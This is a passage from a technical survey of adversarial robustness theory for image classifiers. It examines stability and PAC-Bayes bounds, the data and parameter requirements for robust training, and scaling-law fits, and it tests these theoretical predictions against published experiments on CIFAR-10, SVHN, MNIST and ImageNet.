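*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) had earlier found a similar term without ε, bounding the distance between the two runs by terms of order α√T and αT/n. Xing, Song and Cheng also constructed a smooth, convex loss for which adversarial training becomes this unstable, so no proof can remove the √T term in general. Xiao and colleagues objected that the bound is the same for a negligible ε as for 16/255, although training with a negligible ε is almost the same as ordinary training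 and generalizes well.

Stability bounds only the gap between training and test error, and that gap can grow without test error rising if training error falls just as fast. Xiao and colleagues therefore add the error from unfinished training, which includes a term D²/(αT) for some constant D. The sum first falls with T and then rises, so there is a best time to stop, which comes earlier when ε is larger. The bound for ordinary training also has a minimum, but at a larger T.

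### Comparing the stability bound with training runs

Xiao and colleagues conclude that with long training, robust test accuracy should fall as ε grows, at a rate between ε√T and εT. They report that experiments on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet agree. The gap also grows with ε in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, but this supports only the direction of the effect.

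However, the size of the bound does not seem to match the experiments. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 pictures, Rice and colleagues' schedule has 391 steps per epoch, and its learning rates add up to about 4,125 over the whole of training. Nobody knows L and L_z for their network, but if both are 1, the ordinary term is 0.17 and the adversarial term is about 259. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The adversary would make the bound about 1,500 times larger, while the robust and standard gaps of the VGG-19 network differ by a factor of only about two.

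The timing is a bigger problem for the theory. About 95% of that sum of learning rates accumulates in the first 100 epochs, but the network starts to overfit after the first learning-rate cut, when the bound grows at a tenth of its former rate. A theory in which harm accumulates in proportion to the learning rate does not obviously explain this.

The assumptions are also doubtful. Deep networks do not have convex losses, and a learning rate of 0.1 satisfies the condition in the second step only if β is at most 10. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) summarizes the bound without convexity as being of order Tᵠε + Tᵠ/n for some exponent q. The smoothness assumption is a deeper problem. ReLU networks have kinks, so their ordinary loss is not smooth either, and the general theory for non-smooth losses gives an unavoidable √T term for ordinary training too.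 Yet ordinary training rarely overfits in this way. Xiao and colleagues reply that the losses of very large networks are nearly smooth, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not establish it for the networks in the experiments.

*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) removes the convexity assumption for two-layer networks. It makes no assumption about the data, allows any initial weights if the network is wide enough, and proves that early stopping limits the generalization bound. This brings the theory closer to neural networks, but the result requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and does not cover the deep networks in which Rice and colleagues observed the drop in test robustness.

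### Bias and variance across perturbation sizes

Stability concerns the effect of replacing one training example. Experimenters can measure how much a network's predictions change when the whole training set is replaced. The variance of a learning method is the average squared spread of its predictions across training sets. Its bias is the squared error of its average prediction. For squared error, the two add up to the expected test error.

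Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, estimated bias and variance by splitting the training set in half and training networks on each half. On CIFAR-10, they used a Wide ResNet and values of ε from 0 to 20/255. The bias rose steadily with ε and made up most of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the smallest ε at which robust training error exceeded 2%, that is, where the network could no longer fit the whole training set under attack. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes from ImageNet.

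The measurements contradict a popular explanation of the gap, which is that adversarial training makes the boundary between classes more jagged. That explanation would suggest that variance is the main problem. Yu and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data made of boxes and found that the measured pattern appeared with ten or more dimensions but not with five or fewer, so two-dimensional pictures of jagged boundaries are a poor guide. The pattern also appeared, at least approximately, in logistic regression, which has no layers. It appeared when they added fresh random noise to the training images at every step, but not when they added noise once before training and kept it fixed.

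The stability account does not easily explain the falling part of the variance curve. The stability bound keeps rising with ε, and if instability also kept rising, we would expect variance to rise too. The fall is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper bound, but it is evidence against reading the theorem as a description of how sensitive trained networks are to their data.

Early stopping fits the stability account better. Yu and colleagues found that stopping at epoch 100 lowered the variance and slightly raised the bias, and that the total error fell for small ε. However, they decomposed the error on clean images. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, clean error improved slightly while robust error rose, so the decomposition may explain little of the late loss of robustness.

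### A PAC-Bayes bound along the training trajectory

*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) proposes an account centred on the cut in learning rate. Training uses small random batches, so the weights at any time are partly random. Xu and Zhang describe the weights by a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread change during training, and use this distribution in a PAC-Bayes bound.

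They approximate the training loss near the current weights by a quadratic function. In each direction it has a curvature λ, the gradients have a noise variance γ, and the weights have a variance σ². With a learning rate α and the momentum setting of 0.9 that they used, the weights settle into a steady state in which

λσ² = 10αγ / (2 − αλ/1.9).

The random spread raises the training loss by an average of half the sum of λσ² over all directions. Xu and Zhang call this rise the curvature-weighted variance. The formula holds only if the curvature λ is below 3.8/α, because the weights would otherwise oscillate out of control. A learning rate α of 0.1 therefore keeps the curvature below 38, and a rate of 0.01 allows up to 380.

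This suggests that test robustness jumps at the first learning-rate cut because α falls tenfold before λ and γ have had time to change, so λσ² falls at least tenfold. The lower learning rate would then let the network move into regions of higher curvature, where it can fit the attacked training pictures more closely. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvatures rose fourfold between epochs 100 and 150 and the gradient noise doubled. The curvature-weighted variance rose along with robust test error. Under ordinary training, curvature also rose after the first cut but dropped almost to zero after the second. AWP kept curvature low throughout.

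The explanation also fits what Rice and colleagues observed on SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01 and the network began to overfit before any cut in that rate.

The link to the PAC-Bayes theorem is weaker than it seems. In the theorem, the curvature-weighted variance is part of the average training loss, and the penalty that limits the difference between training and test loss is the divergence from the prior. Xu and Zhang plot part of this divergence alongside the variance, and that part stays roughly constant within each stage while the network overfits. They also leave several terms out of their plots and estimate the others from at most 20 directions, in a network with about 11 million weights. Their curves can therefore be compared with test error but don't give a numerical bound on it.

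The second cut, at epoch 150, is also difficult for the theory to explain, because the curvature-weighted variance again falls sharply but test robustness gets worse. Xu and Zhang could answer that the variance is already small by then, so reducing it further achieves little. That may be right, but it depends on the relative size of terms that the theory does not fix in advance.

### Predictions made in advance

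Rice and colleagues published their training curves in 2020, before any of these analyses, so none of the analyses predicted robust overfitting or the benefit of early stopping. Xiao and colleagues rejected the previous bound because it lacked ε and required their own to include it, so they did not discover the role of ε from their bound. Yu and colleagues provided data rather than a theory, but their measurements predate the 2022 bound and could have been used to test it.

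The stability account did lead to new interventions. If the jumps in the gradient cause the harm, smoothing the loss should reduce it. Xing and colleagues added random noise to the weights and images during training and observed better generalization in deep networks. This prediction was only partly new, because others had already used weight noise to improve robustness. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* replaces the loss with its Moreau envelope, a smoothed version that takes the lowest loss nearby plus a penalty for distance. This removes the term with ε from the bound, and the method reduced robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. That result is the best evidence for the account, although smoothing may also help for other reasons, such as a looser fit to the training set.

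The curvature account mostly organizes facts that were already known. Wu and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss becomes more sensitive to the weights as the gap widens. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) derived a curvature term, the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, from a PAC-Bayes bound to reduce overfitting.

The two accounts disagree about an easy experiment, which is to keep the learning rate at 0.1 for all 200 epochs. The sum of learning rates would nearly double, so the stability bound would allow a larger gap than under the usual schedule. The limit on curvature would stay at 38, so Xu and Zhang's account implies little overfitting. The first half of their run favours their account, since robust test error fell and then levelled off while the learning rate remained at 0.1.

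## How much data robust training needs

Rice and colleagues tried several remedies for robust overfitting, and only extra images clearly improved on early stopping. Two years earlier, Schmidt and colleagues had proved, for a model simple enough to work through by hand, that robust accuracy can require far more data than standard accuracy.

### Two overlapping Gaussians

The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example is

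x = yθ + σg,

where θ is an unknown vector of d numbers and g is Gaussian noise, independent in every coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4), roughly the most noise at which a single example is still enough for standard accuracy.

A simple learner averages y·x over its training examples, uses the result as weights w, and classifies a new input by the sign of Σ wᵢxᵢ. Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1, and σ = 3. After one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 3, so the weights are mostly noise. But this noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so their products largely cancel in the sum. The score for the correct label averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

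An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise in the weights does not cancel in this sum. The sum is about 25,000, so with ε = 0.5 the attacker subtracts about 12,600, and the classifier fails on almost every input. Averaging four examples halves this noise, so the attacker can subtract only about 7,300. The remaining 2,700 is about five standard deviations above zero.

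After n examples, the noise in each weight is σ/√n. While this noise dominates, the attacker subtracts about 0.8εσd/√n from a score of about d. The classifier therefore needs on the order of ε²σ² examples, which is of order ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better:

1. Draw θ at random and give the learner n examples.
2. From these examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector z, whose coordinates have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)).
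3. As far as the learner can tell, new positive examples are centred on z and new negative ones on −z, with the same spread.
4. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract z from positive examples and add it to negative ones. The two classes then look identical, and any classifier is reduced to guessing.

The largest of d Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times the typical one, so the attack works as long as n is below the order of ε²√d/ln d. The expected robust error is then at least (1 − 1/d)/2 for any algorithm, regardless of its computing power. The attacker needs to know the training data but not the classifier. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves a similar gap for a more general family of Gaussian models.

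### The factor for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

With ε fixed and constants dropped, robust learning in this model needs about √d/ln d times as many examples as standard learning. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, the factor is 55.4/8.0, or about 7. For ImageNet pictures at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, where d = 150,528, it is about 33.

The first reason not to treat these numbers as forecasts is that the theorem's constants matter. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem with explicit constants for a model in which standard accuracy takes n₀ examples. The lower bound on examples for robust accuracy is n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀)/(8 ln d). With n₀ = 1 and ε at its upper limit of 1/2, this is 0.2 examples for d = 3,072 and one example for d = 150,528. This version therefore proves no gap between standard and robust accuracy at CIFAR-10's dimension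 of 3,072, where the corresponding guarantee for the averaging learner requires 55 examples. A larger n₀ makes the factor multiplying n₀ in the lower bound even smaller.

The dimension of a photograph is also a poor substitute for d. In the model, the noise in each coordinate is independent, whereas neighbouring pixels are usually alike. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel would raise the factor from 7 to 33 without making the picture harder to classify. Schmidt and colleagues also note that the noise in real images may be much smaller than in the model, and that the lower bound applies to algorithms that work for most values of θ. An algorithm with built-in knowledge about images, such as one that uses a convolutional architecture, might avoid the bound.

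### Binary data

In the second model, each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for standard accuracy.

Linear classifiers have the same difficulty as before, because even with ideal weights the average score is only 2τd, and the attacker subtracts εd. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier is robust when ε exceeds 3τ, and that below this limit a linear learner needs on the order of ε²d/ln d examples. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes every perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. Two kinds of data can therefore be equally easy to classify but differ by a factor of about √d in how many examples robustness requires.

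This model predicted that a rounding step would reduce the number of examples needed, and on MNIST it did so sharply. Schmidt and colleagues added the step by replacing the network's first layer with two fixed thresholding channels, which can only reduce what the network can represent. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to black or white. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn such filters by themselves.

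Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and concluded that networks need more examples to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same standard accuracy. This had to be true, since robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. The SVHN results are better evidence that robustness takes more data. As the training set grew towards the full 600,000 or more images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did, which suggests that the additional images mainly improved robustness.

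### Unlabelled pictures

Carmon and colleagues noticed that in the Gaussian model the additional examples do not need labels. Their learner, which uses a method called self-training, works as follows:

1. Average the n₀ labelled examples. The resulting classifier has a standard error of at most 1/3, although it is not robust.
2. Use it to guess a label for each unlabelled example.
3. Average the unlabelled examples, each multiplied by its guessed label.

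If a third of the guesses are wrong, the wrong ones cancel half of the right ones, and the average contains θ multiplied by about 1/3. The proof guarantees a multiplier of at least 1/6. Shrinking θ doesn't change the classifier, because a linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights. The noise averages out as the number of unlabelled examples grows, so the direction of the weights approaches that of θ.

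The guarantee requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the corresponding guarantee with labels, but this ratio does not grow with d. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proved the same result up to constants. If only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant, however, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total.

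To test the idea on CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. They labelled these pictures using an ordinarily trained network, then trained a Wide ResNet on them and the CIFAR-10 training set with the TRADES loss. Its robust accuracy under the strongest of several attacks was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Carmon and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the extra pictures.

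The SVHN experiment tests how much labels matter. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images, 86.0% after adding 531,000 unlabelled ones, and 86.4% when the added images had their true labels. The added images gave 10.7 of the 11.1 percentage points gained even without labels. This is one of the theory's best results, because the idea for the experiment came from the Gaussian model, which correctly predicted that labels would matter little.

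The model also implies that extra data should help robustness much more than standard accuracy. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 pictures for ordinary training, standard accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%. This seems to fit the prediction, although standard accuracy had little room to improve. The extra pictures removed about 10% of the remaining errors in ordinary training and 16% in adversarial training, so the contrast is much smaller by this measure.

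About half of the gain came from the first 100,000 images, but its size followed no clear rule. Carmon and colleagues warn that difficulties in tuning the training make the trend hard to interpret.

Researchers still use the Gaussian model to motivate new methods. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that about √d unlabelled points close the gap, and use this to support a penalty on inconsistent predictions. In practice, the unlabelled points in such methods are usually altered copies of the labelled pictures. The theorem does not cover these copies because they are not independent examples.

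### Generated pictures

Suitable photographs are hard to find, so researchers generated more images with diffusion models, networks that convert random noise into pictures resembling their training data. The table gives accuracies for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, RobustBench's suite of attacks. The first two rows come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), and the last comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024).

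| Work | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 million | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

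The last figure was the highest on CIFAR-10 when Bartoldson and colleagues published it in 2024, and others may have passed it since.

In Wang and colleagues' three runs, robust accuracy rose with the number of pictures, but the runs with more pictures also trained for longer: 400 epochs with 1 million pictures, 800 with 5 million and 2,000 with 50 million. A smaller network reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million pictures and 2,400 epochs, and 67.17% with 50 million pictures and 1,600 epochs. Longer training normally reduces robustness on test data, but Wang and colleagues report that generated pictures eliminated this effect, called robust overfitting.

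The quality of generated pictures matters as well as their number. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. Wang and colleagues used a newer generator with an FID of 1.97, compared with 3.17 for the older one. With the smaller network, one million pictures from the newer generator gave almost the same robust accuracy as 100 million from the older one (63.35% and 63.38%). The theorems account only for the number of examples, n, and assume that all of them come from the same distribution as the test data. Generated pictures come from a slightly different distribution, so their number cannot simply replace n.

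A more fundamental problem with using these results to confirm the theorem is that the diffusion model Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had learned only from CIFAR-10. The lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including one that fits a diffusion model and then trains on its output. So n stayed at 50,000 while robust accuracy rose from 57% to 71%.

Schmidt and colleagues suggested in 2018 that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The later results show that its 50,000 photographs contained much more useful information than adversarial training was extracting, so low robust accuracy is not good evidence that a dataset is too small. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem still holds, since the diffusion model may supply the kind of prior knowledge about images that they allowed for.

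### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked pictures:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and F is their FID. The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the dataset grows. The third term sets a lower limit on the loss that depends only on the quality of the images. A second fit converts the loss, L, to a robust accuracy of roughly 1.26 − 0.75L.

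For their best network, N is 366 million and D is 500 million. D exceeds the 300 million pictures available because training used some of them more than once. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, so the predicted robust accuracy is about 74%, close to the measured 73.71%. The formula also predicted the losses well for pictures from two generators not used to fit it.

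The formula suggests that further scaling would bring limited gains. Ten times as many pictures would reduce the second term from 0.08 to 0.04 and raise accuracy by slightly more than two points. With unlimited pictures of this quality and a network of unlimited size, accuracy would level off at about 84%, or at about 90% if the pictures were perfect (F = 0). Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that coming close to 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 700 million times as many as they used to train their best network.

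With the same amount of computation that produced the 70.69% network, they reached 71.59% by training a network less than a third of the size on more images.

The ceiling is less certain than the rest of the curve because it depends on the chosen formula. A variant that accounts for overfitting to poor pictures has a loss floor of 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. Another fit has no floor. For 10²⁵ operations and pictures from one generator, it predicts a loss of 0.50 (about 88% accuracy), whereas the formula with a floor predicts 0.61 (about 80%). Deciding between the two would take a training run thousands of times larger than any in the study. The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain, because it extends a straight line well beyond the networks used to fit it.

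### The comparison with people

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for an explanation of the ceiling in the test pictures. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of these pictures and were right about 64% of the time. If they had classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy over all 10,000 pictures would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

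Some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. A horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and the language model GPT-4 to class 727 pictures as invalid. On the remaining 9,273, the network scored 79.49% and the people an estimated 96.46%. Changes within the 8/255 limit are supposed to leave the true label unchanged, but the invalid pictures suggest the limit is too large for part of CIFAR-10.

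The agreement at 90% may still be a coincidence. The three participants were familiar with the dataset, and the attack had targeted the network, not them. Their accuracy on the unaltered versions of the pictures was about 25 points higher, at roughly 89%, so about 300 of their roughly 950 errors on the altered pictures would probably have occurred without an attack.

The human results do not establish Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible. A classifier passes the benchmark if it gives the original label, even to an altered picture that now looks like something else to people. Proving that no classifier can score perfectly would require showing that the boxes of allowed changes around two pictures from different classes overlap.

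### Fitted exponents and theoretical rates

The fitted exponent of 0.23 means that halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes about 20 times as many pictures. By comparison, Montasser's bound for bagging falls as 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. Halving bounds that fall as 1/√n, including those based on Rademacher complexity with fixed norms, takes four times the data. The perturbation budget in *Concave Certificates* shrinks much more slowly, as n^(−1/784) for MNIST. The fitted rate lies between the last two.

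This does not refute the theorems. They give upper limits on error, and for networks of this size those limits are vacuous throughout the range that Bartoldson and colleagues tested. The bagging theorem also assumes that some network in the class has no robust error, which is inconsistent with a floor on that error. The exponent does not measure the effect of data alone, because nearly all of the runs behind the fit used each picture only once, so a larger dataset also meant longer training.

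In the Gaussian model, robust accuracy is no better than guessing below about ε²√d/ln d examples and nearly perfect above a constant times ε²√d. For large d, these two thresholds differ only by a factor proportional to ln d, so accuracy should rise over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. On CIFAR-10, however, robust accuracy rose slowly, from 65.54% to 73.71%, as the number of generated images went from 1 million to 300 million. Experiments have confirmed that more data helps and that robustness keeps benefiting from it for longer than standard accuracy does, but they have not confirmed any rate the theory predicts.

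### When more data widens the difference in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove that more training data can widen the gap between adversarially and ordinarily trained models rather than narrow it. They define this gap as the clean test loss of the adversarially trained model minus that of the ordinarily trained one, which is different from the robust generalization gap.

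This analysis uses the Gaussian model with the linear loss −y Σ wᵢxᵢ and restricts every weight to between −W and W. Ordinary training then sets each weight to W or −W, according to the sign of the average of y·xᵢ over the training data. Adversarial training does the same if the absolute value of that average is greater than ε. Otherwise, it sets the weight to zero, because the attacker could cancel anything the coordinate contributes.

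Let μ be the true average for a coordinate. With very few examples, the measured average is mostly noise, so ignoring the coordinate costs little. As the data grow, the measured average settles near μ, and two things can happen:

- If μ is larger than ε, the measured average eventually stays above ε, and both models use the coordinate. The gap first widens and then shrinks to zero.
- If μ is smaller than ε, adversarial training becomes more and more certain to ignore a coordinate that ordinary training uses correctly. The gap keeps widening and approaches a positive limit.

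When all coordinates have the same μ and the same noise σ, the widening in the first case lasts at least until n reaches 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ)) · (σ/μ)². This bound is about 37 examples when μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.99, and it grows without limit as ε approaches μ.

The second case is less alarming than it seems. If ε exceeds μ in every coordinate, the attacker can shift both classes to the same centre, so there is no robust classifier for adversarial training to find. The linear loss also keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified inputs grow, so a growing gap in loss need not mean a growing gap in accuracy.

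Chen and colleagues tested the effect beyond their two classification models only in linear regression. But they cite earlier experiments in which more data for adversarial training lowered standard accuracy, so the first, widening phase may occur in neural networks with small training sets. For training sets the size of CIFAR-10 or larger, the evidence suggests that more data narrows the gap. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, the additional 500,000 pictures raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7% under adversarial training and from 96.0% to 96.4% under ordinary training, which reduced the gap from 11.1 to 6.7 points.

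## How many parameters a smooth fit needs

In Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling experiments, robustness improved with network size as well as with the amount of data. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) offers a possible reason. A model with about as many parameters as there are training labels can usually fit the labels exactly. Bubeck and Sellke prove that a smooth fit needs about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of values in each input.

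### The universal law of robustness

Suppose each of n training inputs has a label y between −1 and 1, and the labels are partly random, for example because annotators make mistakes. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. A model that gives the correct average label for every input still has a squared error of about σ², so a model with a clearly lower training error must have fitted some of the noise. The law states that, with high probability, every model f in a class with p parameters satisfies

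(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − η  ⟹  Lip(f) ≥ C · (η/σ) · √(nd/p).

Here η is how far the training error is below the noise level, Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance, and C stands for a constant and some logarithms. The inputs are scaled to length about 1. Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters.

The theorem is false without its condition that the parameters are not astronomically large. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network whose single adjustable parameter can be large enough to encode every label in the dataset. For deep networks, the bound also weakens with the square root of the depth, unless the product of the layers' spectral norms stays moderate.

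### Isoperimetry and the proof

The theorem also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function is nearly constant on almost all of them. Take points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. The height of a point above the equator is a function with Lipschitz constant 1. It could be anywhere between −1 and 1, but its standard deviation is only 1/28, so more than 99% of the points lie within 0.1 of the equator. Isoperimetry requires similar behaviour of every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L:

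P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) ),

where c is a constant of the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy it with a moderate c, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and the model must fit them exactly. Constants are omitted here.

1. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Its average value is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, f takes that label's value with probability at most exp(−d/L²).
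2. About half of the n inputs carry that label. The inputs are independent, so f fits them all with probability at most exp(−nd/L²).
3. For a list of N such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²).
4. A class with p parameters is infinite, but a fine grid of parameter values reduces it to a finite list, here called a net, as in the proof for adversarial Rademacher complexity. The logarithm of its length is about p, times a logarithm.

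A fit is therefore unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p). For ordinary labels, which are only partly random, Bubeck and Sellke show that if a model's training error is below the noise level, its predictions must correlate with the random part of the labels. They bound that correlation in the same way.

They also show that the law is nearly the best possible. In high dimensions, random inputs on a sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart. A function with a smooth bump of height yᵢ around each training input, and zero elsewhere, fits the data perfectly with a moderate Lipschitz constant. Describing it takes n(d + 1) numbers. But a new input also lies far from every training input, so the function returns zero for it. A model can therefore have the size and smoothness that the law requires and still be useless on new data.

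### The numbers for real datasets

The table compares nd with the sizes of robustly trained networks. The ImageNet row uses Bubeck and Sellke's round figures for the dataset and for 2021 networks.

| Training set | n | d | nd | Parameters in use | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million | 3 million | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | 36.5 million (Wide ResNet-28-10) | 2 |
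| CIFAR-10, generated pictures | 300 million | 3,072 | 920 billion | 366 million | 50 |
| ImageNet | 14 million | 200,000 | 2.8 trillion | 0.1 to 1 billion | 53 to 170 |

On the original CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet has about a quarter of nd parameters, which may still be enough for robustness because the usual attack does not require a Lipschitz constant as low as 1. The values in CIFAR-10 pictures have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, so a typical picture is about 14 units from the average picture. An attack within the 8/255 limit moves it by at most 1.74 units, or one-eighth of that distance. If the labels are +1 and −1, such an attack cannot change the sign of a fitted model's answer unless the model's Lipschitz constant, measured in units of that distance, exceeds 8. A constant of 8 requires nd/64 parameters under the law, ignoring constant factors, or about 2.4 million.

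The factor η/σ lowers the requirement further. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is wrong. If 3.3% of two-valued labels are flipped at random, σ² is 0.13. A model that fits every label has η = σ², so the bound becomes 0.36 · √(nd/p). On CIFAR-10, even a Lipschitz constant of 1 would then require only 20 million parameters, and the Wide ResNet has more than that.

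The constants matter even more. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version without hidden constants, in which the lower bound is

(η/512) · √(nd/(cQ)),

where Q is p times a logarithm, plus a small term. At this noise level, 99% confidence requires about 1.9 million training examples, so the theorem does not apply to CIFAR-10 at all. If it did, the bound for the Wide ResNet would be about 0.0002 with c = 1. Any function that is +1 at one point of a unit sphere and −1 at another already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, and a better proof may improve them greatly. For now, though, the figure of nd parameters is a scaling rule and not a proved minimum for any dataset in the table.

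### Mądry and colleagues' capacity experiment

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an MNIST experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who trained a small convolutional network against PGD and repeatedly doubled the width of its layers. The smallest networks gave the same answer for every digit, although they learned well when trained on unaltered pictures. In Bubeck and Sellke's reading, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, then rose slowly to 95% at 3 million.

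With d set to all 784 pixels, nd is 47 million, far above either number. Bubeck and Sellke argue that digits occupy only a small part of the space of all pictures, so an effective dimension should replace d. They assume a value between 15 and 150, which gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters. They note that this is much closer to the observed range than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which by their estimate gives on the order of 10,000.

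This comparison supports the law less than it seems to, because the law misses the jump in accuracy by a similar factor to the rule of one parameter per picture. That rule gives 60,000 parameters, about a third of the number at which accuracy jumped, while the law's lowest value is more than four times the number at the jump. The law does better only for the later rise from 90% to 95%. Its prediction also spans a factor of ten, because the effective dimension is uncertain by that much.

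The same reasoning led Bubeck and Sellke to suggest that robust networks for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, which would explain why nobody had trained a good one. The networks then trained for ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion. With 14 million pictures, the suggested range implies an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. However, they cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, and with that value the law requires only 560 million parameters, which was within the range already in use. They argue for a larger value because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, but they do not calculate how much larger it should be. They call the whole discussion "highly speculative" and point out that the experiment measured robust test accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean smoothness.

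### Networks that do not fit the noise

The law applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level, and many of the most robust networks probably do not. Nearly all the runs behind Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formula used each generated picture once. A network cannot memorize the errors in labels it has not yet seen, so its average error on such data stays at or above the noise level. The value of 50 in the table is therefore not a prediction for their best network, which reused some pictures, but few of them often. If the law applied to that network, going from 50,000 photographs to 300 million generated pictures should have made smooth networks much harder to obtain, but robust accuracy rose.

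Bubeck and Sellke observe that one could also avoid the law by stopping training early, when training error reaches the noise level, and they cite the experiments of Rice and colleagues as confirmation. But in those experiments the widest networks were more robust even at the best stopping point, well before they fitted their attacked training images. The benefit of width at that point therefore needs some explanation other than the number of parameters required to fit noise smoothly.

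The adversarially trained VGG-19 described earlier fit all its training data with about 20 million parameters, an eighth of nd. Wu and colleagues report that a model with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. Both results are compatible with the law once the size of the attack is taken into account, but they show that nd is not a practical threshold for robust fitting on this dataset.

The Lipschitz constant is a poor substitute for robust accuracy because it measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions that contain no photographs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function is almost flat at typical inputs and steep only in a few places. The law forces a small model to be steep somewhere, but that steepness may not help an attacker who starts from a new picture.

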